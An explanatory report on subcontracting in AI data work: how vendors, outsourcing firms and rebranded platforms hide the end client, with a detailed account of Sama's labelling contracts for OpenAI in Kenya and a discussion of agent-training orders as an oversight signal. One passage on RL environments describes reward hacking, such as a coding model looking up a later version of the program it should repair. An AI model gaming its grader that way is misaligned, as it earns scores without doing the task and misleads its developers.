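# How subcontracting in AI data work hides the end client, and what that means for detecting agent training

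## Who stands between an AI developer and the people who make its training data

Data work is paid human work that collects, labels, writes, rates or checks data for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Large AI developers need a lot of it and buy much of it from other companies, some of which subcontract the job before it reaches a worker. The end client, at the top of this chain, is the organisation whose AI system the data will train or test. A data vendor is a company that sells training data, human feedback or training environments to AI developers. Each contractual step between the end client and the worker is a tier, and the end client's name can drop out of the paperwork at any tier.

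### From labelled pictures to tasks for agents

For a long time, data outsourcing meant labelling pictures and text, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese data trade. For example, a worker draws a box around each pedestrian in a street photograph, and a car's software learns to recognise pedestrians from many thousands of these boxes. The news agency AFP describes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works from home for five labelling platforms and earns 5 to 25 US cents per task.

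Chatbots brought a different job. A language model produces several answers to the same question, a worker marks the better one, and the developer trains the model towards the kind of answer that people prefer. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Other workers write example answers or rate the output of products already in use. Kirn Gill II, for example, rates search quality for Google products at the vendor TELUS, according to the American communications workers' union CWA.

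Demand has since moved towards AI agents, systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. An agent learns by trial and reward in a reinforcement-learning (RL) environment, a simulated workplace with tasks and an automatic grader, where mistakes do no harm. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of the Airbnb website with realistic listings, prices and filters. The task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates. The model makes many attempts, the grader scores each final answer, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

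Good tasks still take human judgement. If a model's attempts all fail or all succeed, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries. The grader also has to withstand reward hacking, in which a model earns the score without doing the task. One researcher gave the example of a coding model that looks up a later version of the program it is supposed to repair. Larger environments also take a lot of invention. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker describes "worlds" that contain all of a company's messages, slides, documents and spreadsheets, along with working copies of programs such as Salesforce.

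An agent-training order is a purchase of environments, tasks, graders or recorded work sessions meant to train an AI agent. A vendor may make these to order for one client, or make them once and sell them to several as off-the-shelf data. Huxiu's informants in China put the price of one record of a user's behaviour at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and the price of one work session with every operation recorded at about 10,000 yuan.

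### The companies in between

An outsourcing firm, or BPO (business process outsourcing company), employs or contracts staff to do a client's work, often in offices abroad. Sama, whose Kenyan staff sorted disturbing text for OpenAI, is one example. The model comes from call centres, and human supervisors oversee the work on site. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) counted 17 firms in content moderation and data annotation, with a reach across 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Of the 67 workers who said where they worked, 37 worked only on the firm's premises.

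A crowdwork platform is a website that hands small paid tasks to many remote independent contractors. Software does most of the supervising. Silva points out in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that contractors are paid by the task, and only if the client approves the result. Amazon opened one of the first large platforms, Mechanical Turk, in 2005.

Specialist vendors sell the work of people with professional training. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* puts Mercor, Surge AI and Turing in this group, as builders of expert datasets for AI labs. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. All three companies now also sell RL environments, and Mercor bought Deeptune in July 2026 to build more of them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build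 training environments for AI agents* (2026). The categories overlap, and Silva counts Mercor among the crowdwork platforms because of how it engages people, regardless of what it sells.

Cloud companies can also act as intermediaries. Amazon recommends data-work vendors to customers through its cloud marketplace, and Microsoft hosts a system that connects directly to vendors such as Appen. Amazon screens the vendors it recommends for cybersecurity and checks whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but Silva found no sign that it screens them for working conditions.

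Developers could do without all of these companies, and some build environments with their own staff, partly to save the vendor's margin and partly to keep their training plans private. But established vendors can supply people at short notice. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main value of the big data companies is that "they have the guys". In Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a buyer of data for leading Chinese developers also calls outside vendors a useful buffer for work at the edge of copyright and privacy law. According to the same article, tiers multiply because some companies can win a big developer's order but lack the capacity to fill it, while others have data but don't know how to sell it, and middlemen make money by connecting them.

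### One order on its way down

Take an invented case. Alder, an AI developer, wants 2,000 spreadsheet tasks with graders, to train an office agent. The chain looks like this:

Alder (end client) → data vendor → outsourcing firm → worker

Alder and the vendor first sign a general contract that covers ownership, confidentiality and liability for all their dealings. They then sign a statement of work for this order, which sets the number of tasks (2,000), the deadline, the quality standard and the price. Alder's name appears on both documents and on the vendor's invoice. The vendor is short of people, so it hires an outsourcing firm in Manila under a separate contract that names the vendor as the customer. The new statement of work has to repeat the specification, because the firm needs it to do the job, but it can leave out Alder's name.

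A project manager in Manila turns the specification into a twenty-page guide, some worked examples and a daily quota. The worker gets these instructions and a login to the software. The firm employs and pays her, under a contract signed before the order. Finished tasks go back up the same chain to Alder, and payment comes down it.

The client's name can be lost without anyone lying, because each company deals only with the companies next to it in the chain and one contract leaves the name out. A vendor can also hide the name deliberately. It may give the project a code name that reveals neither the client nor the purpose, or recruit workers under a different brand from the one it uses to sell to clients.

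Real subcontracting chains are less orderly. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. At the bottom of the chain, seven of the 63 workers who answered Pidoux and colleagues' question about contract length had no contract, and GIZ (2026), the German government's development agency, reports that many data workers lack written terms of employment. A contract may also give a data labeler's job title as customer service representative.

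Huxiu, citing another Chinese outlet, describes a leading Beijing developer's order for 100,000 question-and-answer items in law, medicine and programming, with a budget of 50 yuan an item. The main contractor paid subcontractors in provincial data parks 30 yuan an item, and they paid campus agents and organisers of part-time work 12 to 15 yuan. The students who did the items received 1.5 to 3 yuan, at most six per cent of the budget. The developer could check only 3 to 5 per cent of the items, so the outsourcing companies polished the first 5 per cent and filled in the rest by script. The account is second-hand, concerns ordinary text data with no AI agents involved, and leaves out whether the students knew the developer's name. It does show that subcontracting can hide the workers from the developer as thoroughly as it can hide the developer from them.

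### How many intermediaries there are

Outsiders have trouble counting these companies because the big developers usually do not name them. Tech Policy Press makes this point using the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of developers' openness. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used. SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinational companies, therefore searched media reports, trade union statements and company publications for firms that supply data work to five developers. Its mapping, by Silva, was published in March 2026.

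Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries. Amazon used 18, and Google and Microsoft used 15 each. These three counts add up to 48, which means many intermediaries must work for two or more of the rivals at once. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but their workers may be elsewhere.

Silva calls the list "likely incomplete", and it almost certainly is, because the method can find only relationships that somebody has made public. The count of 30 is therefore a minimum, and clients that keep their vendors private are the most likely to be missing. The list also doesn't show how many subcontractors work under each vendor. The company database Crunchbase shows almost 500 firms in AI data collection and labelling, so the wider market is far larger. Estimates of its value deserve some suspicion. Arends quotes a forecast of $1.2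 billion in 2024 and $10.2 billion in 2034, but Mercor alone now pays contractors about $1.5 billion a year.

A single client sometimes supplies between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, and the vendor's managers must know who a client of that size is if it pays in its own name. Google accounted for roughly 30 per cent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, and Appen then had to cut costs by $13.5 million. Managers could more plausibly be unaware of who is behind a small order, or one that comes through another company.

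### Who may not know the client

Workers, vendors, and the public and its regulators can each be unaware of who the data is for. The reasons differ, and one group can be unaware even if the others know, so the complaint that "nobody knows who the data is for" conflates three separate problems.

Many workers do know who the end client is. Arends spoke to a Sama employee in Nairobi, identified as Grace, who trained AI systems for Meta on the night shift. She worked in Meta's own software, and Meta's system tracked her breaks. Of the 68 people who told Pidoux and colleagues where they had worked, 15 named Facebook or Meta, and most of those also named an outsourcing firm. Workers who know the client may still be unable to tell anyone. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 42 reported strict confidentiality agreements. An outsider who hears nothing from workers therefore cannot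 tell whether they don't know the client or aren't allowed to name it.

Hiding the end client from the vendor would take a different arrangement, such as a front buyer. This is a company that places an order in its own name on behalf of an undisclosed client, so the vendor could have a real contract that doesn't name the end client. Even when everyone in the chain knows who the end client is, the public may not. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026) compares the trade with the garment industry after the Rana Plaza factory collapse of 2013, and finds that AI supply chains have no equivalent system of public supplier disclosure or independent verification.

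| Who may not know the end client | How the name can fail to arrive | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Contract, instructions and pay all come from the firm or platform | Mixed. Arends and Pidoux and colleagues found workers who knew; confidentiality agreements show secrecy, which is a different thing |
| Project manager | The specification comes without the name | Inference only: a manager can run the job from the specification |
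| Subcontractor | Its customer is the vendor | Thin. Huxiu documents repeated resale of an order, but not who knew the developer |
| Vendor | A front buyer orders in its own name | Indirect. Sellers told Barber and Denain that they cannot always see how a customer uses an environment, though they knew the customer |
| Public | Developers do not name their suppliers | Strong. Silva and Tech Policy Press both report it |
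| Regulator | No system of public supplier disclosure exists | Good for routine knowledge, per GIZ; a regulator with power to demand records could learn more |

### Why purchases might serve as a signal

The buyer's name matters for AI safety because some people propose letting developers build narrow tools, such as a program that reads X-rays, while barring them from building general autonomous agents. Enforcing such a limit requires a way to notice violations. Outsiders cannot inspect the computers used for training, but an agent-training order goes to another company, and its content is evidence of what the developer is building. A maker of X-ray software, for example, has little use for a copy of Salesforce with 500 office tasks and graders. Developers seem to regard their orders as revealing. When Meta announced in 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of the vendor Scale AI, Google left,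 reportedly to keep Meta from learning its priorities. Journalists have also tied some purchases to buyers. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the newsletter ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages that suggested purchases by an Alibaba employee, but did not identify the goods. Even when both the goods and the buyer are known, orders are imperfect evidence, because a developer that builds its own environments buys nothing, and a buyer may want an environment only to test a model (one startup employee told Barber and Denain that orders for training are 10 to 20 times as common). If subcontracting hides the buyer's name, someone who recognises an agent-training order still cannot tell which developer placed it.

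## The Sama contracts for OpenAI in Kenya

OpenAI's purchase of labelled text from Sama in 2021 and 2022 is the best-documented case of data work for a client whose name the public did not know. Sama was an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, with most of its workers in Kenya. The main account is *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation that draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies, including payslips, and interviews with four Sama employees who had worked on the project. Other workers later spoke to reporters under their own names, and their testimony is the best evidence of what the staff knew.

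### A detector for toxic text

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model before ChatGPT, wrote fluently but was prone to violent and racist remarks, which it had learned from the internet text it was trained on. Cleaning that data by hand would have taken even hundreds of people decades, so OpenAI decided to train an AI detector on labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. It could use the detector to check ChatGPT's answers before users saw them and to remove toxic passages from the training data of later models.

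In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. In November, OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of text passages. *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a Wall Street Journal podcast episode with three of the workers, reports that some passages came from the internet and others were written by AI systems. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the passages before Sama received them.

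Perrigo counts around three dozen workers in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most were "agents", the most junior labellers, who read and categorised each passage. Quality analysts checked their labels. Richard Mathenge, who led one of the teams, told TheWrap (*He Helped Train ChatGPT*) that the categories included child sexual abuse material and erotic, illegal and nonsexual content. The Wall Street Journal reports a workforce of about 50, perhaps because its count includes supervisors or people who joined later.

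Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or about one every two minutes at the upper end. Sama said the number was 70, or about one every eight minutes. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. All four of Perrigo's interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally, and Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on Mathenge's team, told TheWrap that it had ended his marriage.

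### Twelve dollars fifty an hour

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, which is the best-supported figure in the case. Perrigo found the rate in the contracts, and CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* reports that 60 Minutes found the same rate in documents it reviewed. When Perrigo asked Sama about the rate, the company defended it and did not dispute it.

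The total is less certain. Both companies said OpenAI never paid the full $200,000, because the work stopped early. OpenAI valued the contracts at "about $150,000 over the course of the partnership". CBS News does not give a total.

It is harder to say what the workers earned. Perrigo reports a basic salary for agents of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 a month for handling explicit content and a commission for speed and accuracy. An agent took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax and could reach $1.44 by exceeding every target. A quality analyst could reach $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52. Other accounts give somewhat different figures:

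| Who gives the figure | Pay per hour | Before or after tax | Share of $12.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo | $1.32 to $2 | After | 11 to 16% |
| Sama, in its reply to Perrigo | $1.46 to $3.74 | After | 12 to 30% |
| The Wall Street Journal | $1.50 to $3.75 | Not stated | 12 to 30% |
| CBS News | $1.50 to $2 | Before | 12 to 16% |
| Mathenge, in TheWrap | About $1, sometimes less | Not stated | About 8% |

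Perrigo's figures deserve the most weight for ordinary labellers, because he saw payslips. Sama's higher range may also be true, since team leaders presumably earned more than agents, but Sama declined to say which jobs paid near the top of it. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) reports that Sama also gave the news site Quartz a monthly range of $210 to $323. For a 45-hour week, that is $1.08 to $1.66 an hour, well below what Sama told Perrigo, though the monthly range may leave out project bonuses.

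On Perrigo's figures, OpenAI paid 9.5 times the lowest take-home wage (12.50 ÷ 1.32) and 6.25 times the highest (12.50 ÷ 2). The remaining $10.50 to $11.18 of each $12.50 was not all profit for Sama, because it included the workers' income tax. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of the quality analysts and team leaders. Calculating the profit would require Sama's accounts.

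The gap between the price the client pays and the wage workers receive also doesn't reliably show how many intermediaries are involved. In Huxiu's account of a Beijing developer's order, at least two layers of middlemen left the students with 3 to 6 per cent of the budget. In Kenya, a single vendor left the workers with 11 to 16 per cent. Someone who knew only the price and the wage could not tell ordinary overheads from another layer of subcontracting.

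At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 covers 16,000 hours of work. Thirty-six people on a 45-hour week would use that up in about ten weeks, yet the contracts were supposed to run for a year. Perrigo does not explain the mismatch. Some workers may have joined late or divided their time between clients, or Sama may have billed only some of their hours. The rate and the total are each well supported, but combining them would not give a reliable estimate of how many people worked on the project.

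### The image order and the early end

In February 2022, Sama began a pilot for a separate OpenAI project to collect sexual and violent images. Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images and charged $787.50, about 56 cents each. The billing document sorted the images by OpenAI's internal codes, including C4, which stood for child sexual abuse.

Such images are illegal in the United States, and the two companies gave different accounts of how they came to be part of the order. Sama said the agreement had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering some illegal categories only after the work had begun. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and that it had never wanted C4 material. It also said it could not confirm whether the files contained any because it had not opened them.

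Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI. It delivered the last batch of labelled text in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end. Most of the labellers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and the rest lost their jobs.

Sama said it ended the work because of the image order, and it later gave The Wall Street Journal a similar reason, citing a dispute over a related project. But four employees told Perrigo that managers had blamed his earlier investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. TIME had published that investigation on 14 February, and in it moderators described watching executions and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days later Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues, "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." The timing makes the employees' account plausible but doesn't rule out Sama's,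 because the image pilot took place in the same month and both problems could have contributed to the decision.

OpenAI gave TheWrap yet another account, saying that it had asked Sama for more information about working conditions and that Sama then told it that it was leaving content moderation. Sama announced that departure only in January 2023, ten months after its last delivery to OpenAI, so this account does little to explain the cancellation.

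### Who knew that the client was OpenAI

Sama knew from the start that its client was OpenAI, which signed the contracts itself. Gonzalez referred to OpenAI by name, although the order was worth only about a twentieth of Sama's $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook. A vendor's senior managers can therefore notice even a small order.

It is less clear what Sama's executives knew about the content of the order. Sama said that the employees who dealt with OpenAI accepted the image request without putting it through the proper channels, and that executives heard of the problem from the team in East Africa. It said that it then dismissed people and introduced new checks on sales. If this is right, Sama's leaders knew who the customer was but not what it had asked for. The purpose of the images is also unclear, since OpenAI did not specify it when Perrigo asked.

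Alex, a labeller who had joined Sama in May 2021, and Bill, who led a team of a few dozen people, told The Wall Street Journal that they did not know at first that they were working for OpenAI. They did not know where the texts came from either. Bill's account shows that, at least for a while, even a team leader could be unaware of the client's name.

Neither Bill nor Mathenge had applied for a job with OpenAI. Bill's team had been labelling traffic signs and trees in street images when the work changed in November, and Mathenge moved from a self-driving car project. Their contracts were with Sama, which could assign them to a new client's work without recruiting anyone. OpenAI sent its text to Sama in batches, which may have made it easier to leave out OpenAI's name. Grace, the Sama employee who trained AI systems for Meta, worked in Meta's own software, so she almost certainly knew who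 the client was.

The podcast does not say when the OpenAI workers learned who the client was. Perrigo's documents contain one clue. In early March 2022, a labeller who was unsure how to classify a passage put the question to OpenAI's researchers in writing. So at least one worker could send questions to the client by then, but may not have known who it was, since people can write questions in a shared document without seeing whose staff will answer them.

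Alex and Bill gave their accounts about a year after the project ended, when they were petitioning the Kenyan parliament to regulate the industry, so they were not neutral witnesses. But their complaints were mainly about pay and psychological harm, and they had little to gain by falsely claiming not to have known who the client was. Sama's replies to The Wall Street Journal dealt with pay and counselling and did not dispute that claim.

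The workers read the material all day but were not sure what they were helping to build. They could see that someone wanted violent and sexual text sorted into categories, but a social network or a search engine could have used the same labels, and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT.

The public learned of the connection on 18 January 2023, when TIME published Perrigo's article. OpenAI does not disclose which outsourcing firms it uses. Perrigo had found out some time earlier, after the Facebook story, according to an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR's *Q&A* (2023)). The article appeared ten months after Sama's last delivery, when ChatGPT was already famous. An outsider who wanted to respond to the order while the work was under way would have had no information to act on. OpenAI may also have used other firms for the same job, but Perrigo told CJR that Sama was the only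 one known to have done it.

A vendor can also remove public traces of a client. After the Facebook story, zeroG, a Lufthansa subsidiary, wanted Sama to remove evidence of their business relationship from its website. Sama did so, and Lufthansa confirmed this to Perrigo.

OpenAI hired Sama, which employed the workers, and Perrigo's account mentions no subcontractor or front buyer. The case therefore does not support the idea that vendors don't know who their clients are. It does show that a client can stay hidden from the public without an elaborate arrangement. OpenAI did not name its vendors, and Sama's staff did not at first know whom they were working for, which was enough to keep OpenAI's role hidden from the public for more than a year.

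### What the two companies said they did not know

OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's workers had contributed to the detector, and called sorting harmful material a necessary step in making its products safer. It said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could have individual counselling and refuse any task without penalty, and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited.

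Sama replied that employees had access to licensed therapists, individually and in groups, at any time. But all four workers Perrigo interviewed said the sessions were rare and unhelpful, and Mathenge told TheWrap that the counsellor asked questions such as "What is your name?"

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not known the labellers received only a small fraction of the $12.50 hourly price. Sama said its leadership had been unaware of the psychological effect on the workers. Both statements are self-serving and hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI's is plausible, though, because a contract with a single hourly price covering everything need not show what the workers are paid.

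### What became of Sama

On 10 January 2023, eight days before Perrigo's article appeared, Sama announced that it would stop content moderation and all natural language work. It let the Facebook contract lapse, cutting about 200 jobs in Nairobi, and said it would concentrate on labelling images. The company blamed the economic climate, according to a Financial Times report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

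Sama's retreat from language work was temporary or incomplete. By late 2025 it was supplying data for generative AI as well as computer vision, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions. Sama had more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda, and their tasks included evaluating AI models. A provider in India supplied another one per cent of the workforce, whom Fairwork did not assess, so some of Sama's work now passed through an additional company.

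Fairwork gave Sama 3 points out of 10, down from 5 in 2023. Sama had raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238), but Fairwork could not confirm that it had kept seven of its earlier promises. Fairwork relied on evidence from management and interviews with 32 workers because Sama did not allow site visits or a survey of all staff. One of Fairwork's principles requires a worker's contract to identify the party that hires the worker. For Sama's staff that party is Sama, so a contract could meet the requirement without naming OpenAI or Meta.

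Sama kept labelling AI data for Meta after it stopped moderating Facebook, according to a news report carried by the American broadcaster WHIO. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya's AI Hub* reports that Meta had been Sama's most important client since about 2017, and that much of the Nairobi office worked only on Meta's projects. In February 2026, Sama workers who knew both the client and the product told journalists that they had seen intimate footage recorded by people wearing Meta's smart glasses. Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) reports that Meta ended the contract less than two months after the story came out. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two events were connected.

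In April Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. That was about a third of the Kenyan workforce Fairwork had counted a few months earlier. On 9 November TIME (2026) reported that Sama was liquidating. Most of the hard evidence about the OpenAI contracts came from internal Sama documents, and it is unclear who will now keep the company's records, including those that name undisclosed clients.

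## Platforms under other names, subcontractors and rented accounts

In Kenya, only one company, Sama, stood between OpenAI and the workers. Other subcontracting chains are longer or harder to trace. A vendor may recruit under a second name or pay other firms to supply its staff, and workers sometimes rent or sell their accounts to strangers. These practices all obscure who is working for whom, but what they hide, and from whom, varies.

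### Scale AI and Remotasks

The best-documented case of a vendor recruiting workers under a separate name is Remotasks, a crowdwork platform that the San Francisco vendor Scale AI created in 2017. Carmakers, AI developers and the US military bought from Scale, but the people who labelled the data signed up with Remotasks. As late as June 2023, neither website mentioned the other.

Scale built up Remotasks to save money. *How Alexandr Wang Turned An Army Of Clickworkers* (Cai, 2023), a Forbes profile of Scale's co-founder, reports that Scale first turned to outside agencies when orders from self-driving-car companies outgrew its workforce. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, fell from about 65 per cent in early 2018 to about 30 per cent by the end of the year. Scale then opened more than a dozen centres in Southeast Asia and Africa to train its own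 labellers. By mid-2019 the margin was 69 per cent, according to a fundraising document that Scale would not comment on.

Remotasks replaced the agencies, which removed a tier from the subcontracting chain. Scale wanted its own workforce to save money, but that doesn't explain why it gave the workforce a different name.

Dzieza (2023) interviewed more than two dozen annotators around the world for *AI Is a Lot of Work*, an article for The Verge and New York Magazine, and most did not know that Scale owned Remotasks. One of them, whom Dzieza calls Joe, had run a training course in Nairobi that took in 50 recruits every two weeks. He trained hundreds of labellers for Scale before learning the company's name from a journalist.

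American workers could be just as uninformed. A woman in Texas answered a generic advertisement for online work, ended up working on Remotasks, and learned only later that the chatbot she was training belonged to Google DeepMind.

The ownership was not hard to find, though. One worker looked it up and found that "I am working for a 25-year-old billionaire", presumably Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder. Nobody had told the others, who had no particular reason to look.

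### Why Scale kept the names apart

Scale AI wrote in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), a statement on its website, that it had made Remotasks a separate platform "to protect customer confidentiality". Early employees instead told Cai that the separation made Scale's strategy less obvious to competitors and shielded the company from scrutiny.

People in the industry told Dzieza that clients insist on confidentiality because annotation reveals so much about systems still in development. Google reportedly left Scale for much the same reason after Meta bought a stake in the company.

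Giving a platform a second name adds only slight protection for the client. In 2022 Scale's website listed customers including Toyota, General Motors and the US Army. A worker who knew that Scale owned Remotasks could have read that list and still not known which customer had ordered the task on the screen. Those customers had presumably agreed to be listed, so they probably didn't mind people knowing that they bought from Scale.

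The employees' explanation fits Scale's business at least as well as Scale's own. Kevin Guo, whose company Hive once ran a rival to Remotasks, told Cai that anyone who builds a team can compete with Scale. That gave Scale a reason to keep quiet about how it had built its team. It also had a reason to avoid scrutiny, since early employees said average pay was pennies an hour, although Scale says it is committed to a living wage. These employees are anonymous, and their account doesn't rule out confidentiality as a further motive. But even on Scale's explanation, the second name was meant to conceal something, and the two accounts differ on what it concealed and who benefited.

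### What Fairwork found

Fairwork (2022) confirmed the link between Scale and Remotasks months before Cai and Dzieza published their articles. It found that Scale passed its projects to more than 240,000 Remotasks workers in over 90 countries.

Fairwork was mainly worried about what clients could see. A client dealt only with Scale, whose website mentioned its "taskers" in passing and gave little idea of who or where they were, so the client might know very little about their working conditions. The brand therefore hid the workers from clients, in addition to hiding Scale from the workers. Fairwork thought that local regulators might overlook the workers too. Cai's article presents the criticism differently, as a complaint that the hidden tie to Scale causes confusion and so leaves workers open to exploitation.

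Scale replied that a separate website for workers can make things clearer for them and for the company. That may be true of instructions and payment, but Fairwork could not verify that workers learned what their tasks were for. It wants platforms to encourage clients to explain this, so that nobody unknowingly helps build autonomous weapons, for example.

Remotasks scored 2 out of 10 in that report, 1 in Fairwork (2023) and 2 again in Fairwork (2025).

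| Year | Score out of 10 | What earned the points | Workers surveyed, all platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | Steps against overwork and a shortage of tasks; a way to appeal against decisions | 613 |
| 2023 | 1 | Steps against overwork and a shortage of tasks | 752 |
| 2025 | 2 | Steps against overwork and a shortage of tasks; protection from health and safety risks | 776 |

Fairwork bases its scores on public documents, evidence from managers and an online survey, and gives a point only for clear evidence. A low score can therefore mean that a platform treats workers badly or that it supplied no proof of treating them well. In its 2023 statement, Scale complained of "misunderstandings and mischaracterizations" about Remotasks in general and cited its own anonymous survey of more than 5,000 workers, nearly 75 per cent of whom rated their satisfaction at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings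 don't show whether the workers knew who owned the platform.

The Fairwork scores are also a poor measure of secrecy, since the point Remotasks gained in 2025 was for health and safety. By then Remotasks was no longer Scale's main platform. Fast Company Middle East describes it as the smaller of two, still used mostly for self-driving cars and other computer vision. The larger one, Outlier, was not among the 16 platforms Fairwork rated that year.

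### Outlier, and a brand that names its owner

Scale launched Outlier in 2023 for work on generative AI. Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news business, spoke to journalists who had taken Outlier projects to supplement or replace their reporting income. The journalists had not heard of the platform until the year before.

Outlier's ownership is public. In *A New Era of Outlier*, an announcement on Scale's website, Zhu (2024) called the platform part of the "Scale family". Outlier's *Our Mission* names Scale AI as its parent company. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* for its workers covers both Outlier and Remotasks, and names an affiliate, Smart Ecosystem, Inc.

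The clients remain unnamed. Zhu, the platform's first general manager, referred to them only as "leading model builders and tech companies". Scale can evidently tell workers who owns the platform without naming its clients, which weakens its explanation for having separated Remotasks. A worker who has identified the vendor may therefore be no closer to identifying the end client.

Zhu mentioned a feature in testing that would let customers search for, screen and invite individual contributors. A customer using it would know who was doing its work, even if the contributors didn't know who the customer was.

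### Surge AI and Toloka

Surge AI, which has sold to some of the same developers as Scale, recruits through a site called DataAnnotation. Two more sites, Taskup and GetHybrid, also appear to belong to Surge. Because the brands differ, workers who discuss their work online may think they work for unrelated companies.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, suggests that workers remember a platform's brand name rather than its parent company's. Respondents named 28 companies as their employers, including DataAnnotation but not Surge. Scale AI, however, is among the four most common answers, even though the workers quoted in the study talk about Outlier. Either people at Outlier know the parent company's name, or the researchers recorded "Scale AI" when workers answered "Outlier".

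Toloka recruits specialists under the name Mindrift. Pidoux and colleagues found that Toloka uses data workers in Africa but has no offices there, so workers can't visit an office or ask a supervisor in person for information that isn't on the website.

Motive is harder to judge in these two cases than in Scale's, where former insiders talked. A vendor could run several sites to attract people with different skills or to test different pay rates, without meaning to hide anything, though the effect on a worker who never learns the owner's name is the same.

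### Staffing firms and other subcontractors

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* also describes a vendor that outsources its hiring to other firms. The study is by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises staff and contractors of Google's parent company. They ran the survey between April and July 2025, recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, and interviewed 15 of the 160 for about an hour each.

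GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, supplies Google with people who rate AI answers. It employs some of them directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. For a worker at one of these firms, Digitive, the chain looks like this:

Google (end client) → GlobalLogic (vendor) → Digitive (staffing firm) → worker

Digitive's workers know that they work on Google's products. One complained of getting no holiday pay or sick leave "even though I work for a trillion-dollar company". Another described a meeting where the person in charge of all rating projects for Google told workers to speed up or lose their jobs.

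Two companies stood between Google and these workers, while only one stood between OpenAI and the Sama labellers, who did not know at first whom they were working for. The number of tiers is therefore a bad guide to what workers know, and it matters more whether anyone in the chain passes on the client's name. The survey can't show how often that happens. The researchers tested their questionnaire on members of a union for Google's workforce and then spread it through worker networks, so they probably reached unusually many people who knew their client.

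This arrangement may hide information from Google, if from anyone. Google could manage its contract with GlobalLogic without knowing which firm employs a particular rater or on what terms. Those terms differ, as staffing firms often hire people as temps, who get no paid holidays, or as contractors, who get neither paid holidays nor sick leave. The study suggests that GlobalLogic uses several firms to make them bid against one another on labour costs. If so, the arrangement obscures who employs whom only as a side effect of saving money.

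Pidoux and colleagues encountered similar confusion in Africa. The team, made up of academics, a non-profit and a union of content moderators, mapped the industry from company websites. They also needed workers to tell them which companies to look at, because firms change their names, trade under several at once, or describe everything they do as call-centre services. Most of the 81 people who answered their questionnaire were former content moderators in Kenya. Only 21 had labelled data, so the results apply less directly to AI training.

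The map connects firms to their clients but does not follow individual orders through subcontractors. The workers' job histories show more about these layers. Two of the paper's authors were moderating Facebook posts at Sama when the project moved to another outsourcing firm, Majorel, with Facebook still the client. They lost their jobs shortly before their contracts ran out. Four respondents listed Facebook or Meta as the company on their contract and named no outsourcing firm, and the researchers could not confirm who had employed them. An investigator who asks workers who they worked for may get the name of the client, the vendor or the platform, and can't assume that these answers mean the same thing.

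A vendor can make its subcontractors easier to reach. When Fairwork (2025) rated HITL, which works through subcontracting partners, the company put the researchers in touch with those partners. The partners supplied evidence, and the contact helped the researchers recruit workers in several parts of the world, some of them in conflict zones. Outsiders would have had trouble finding these subcontractors on their own.

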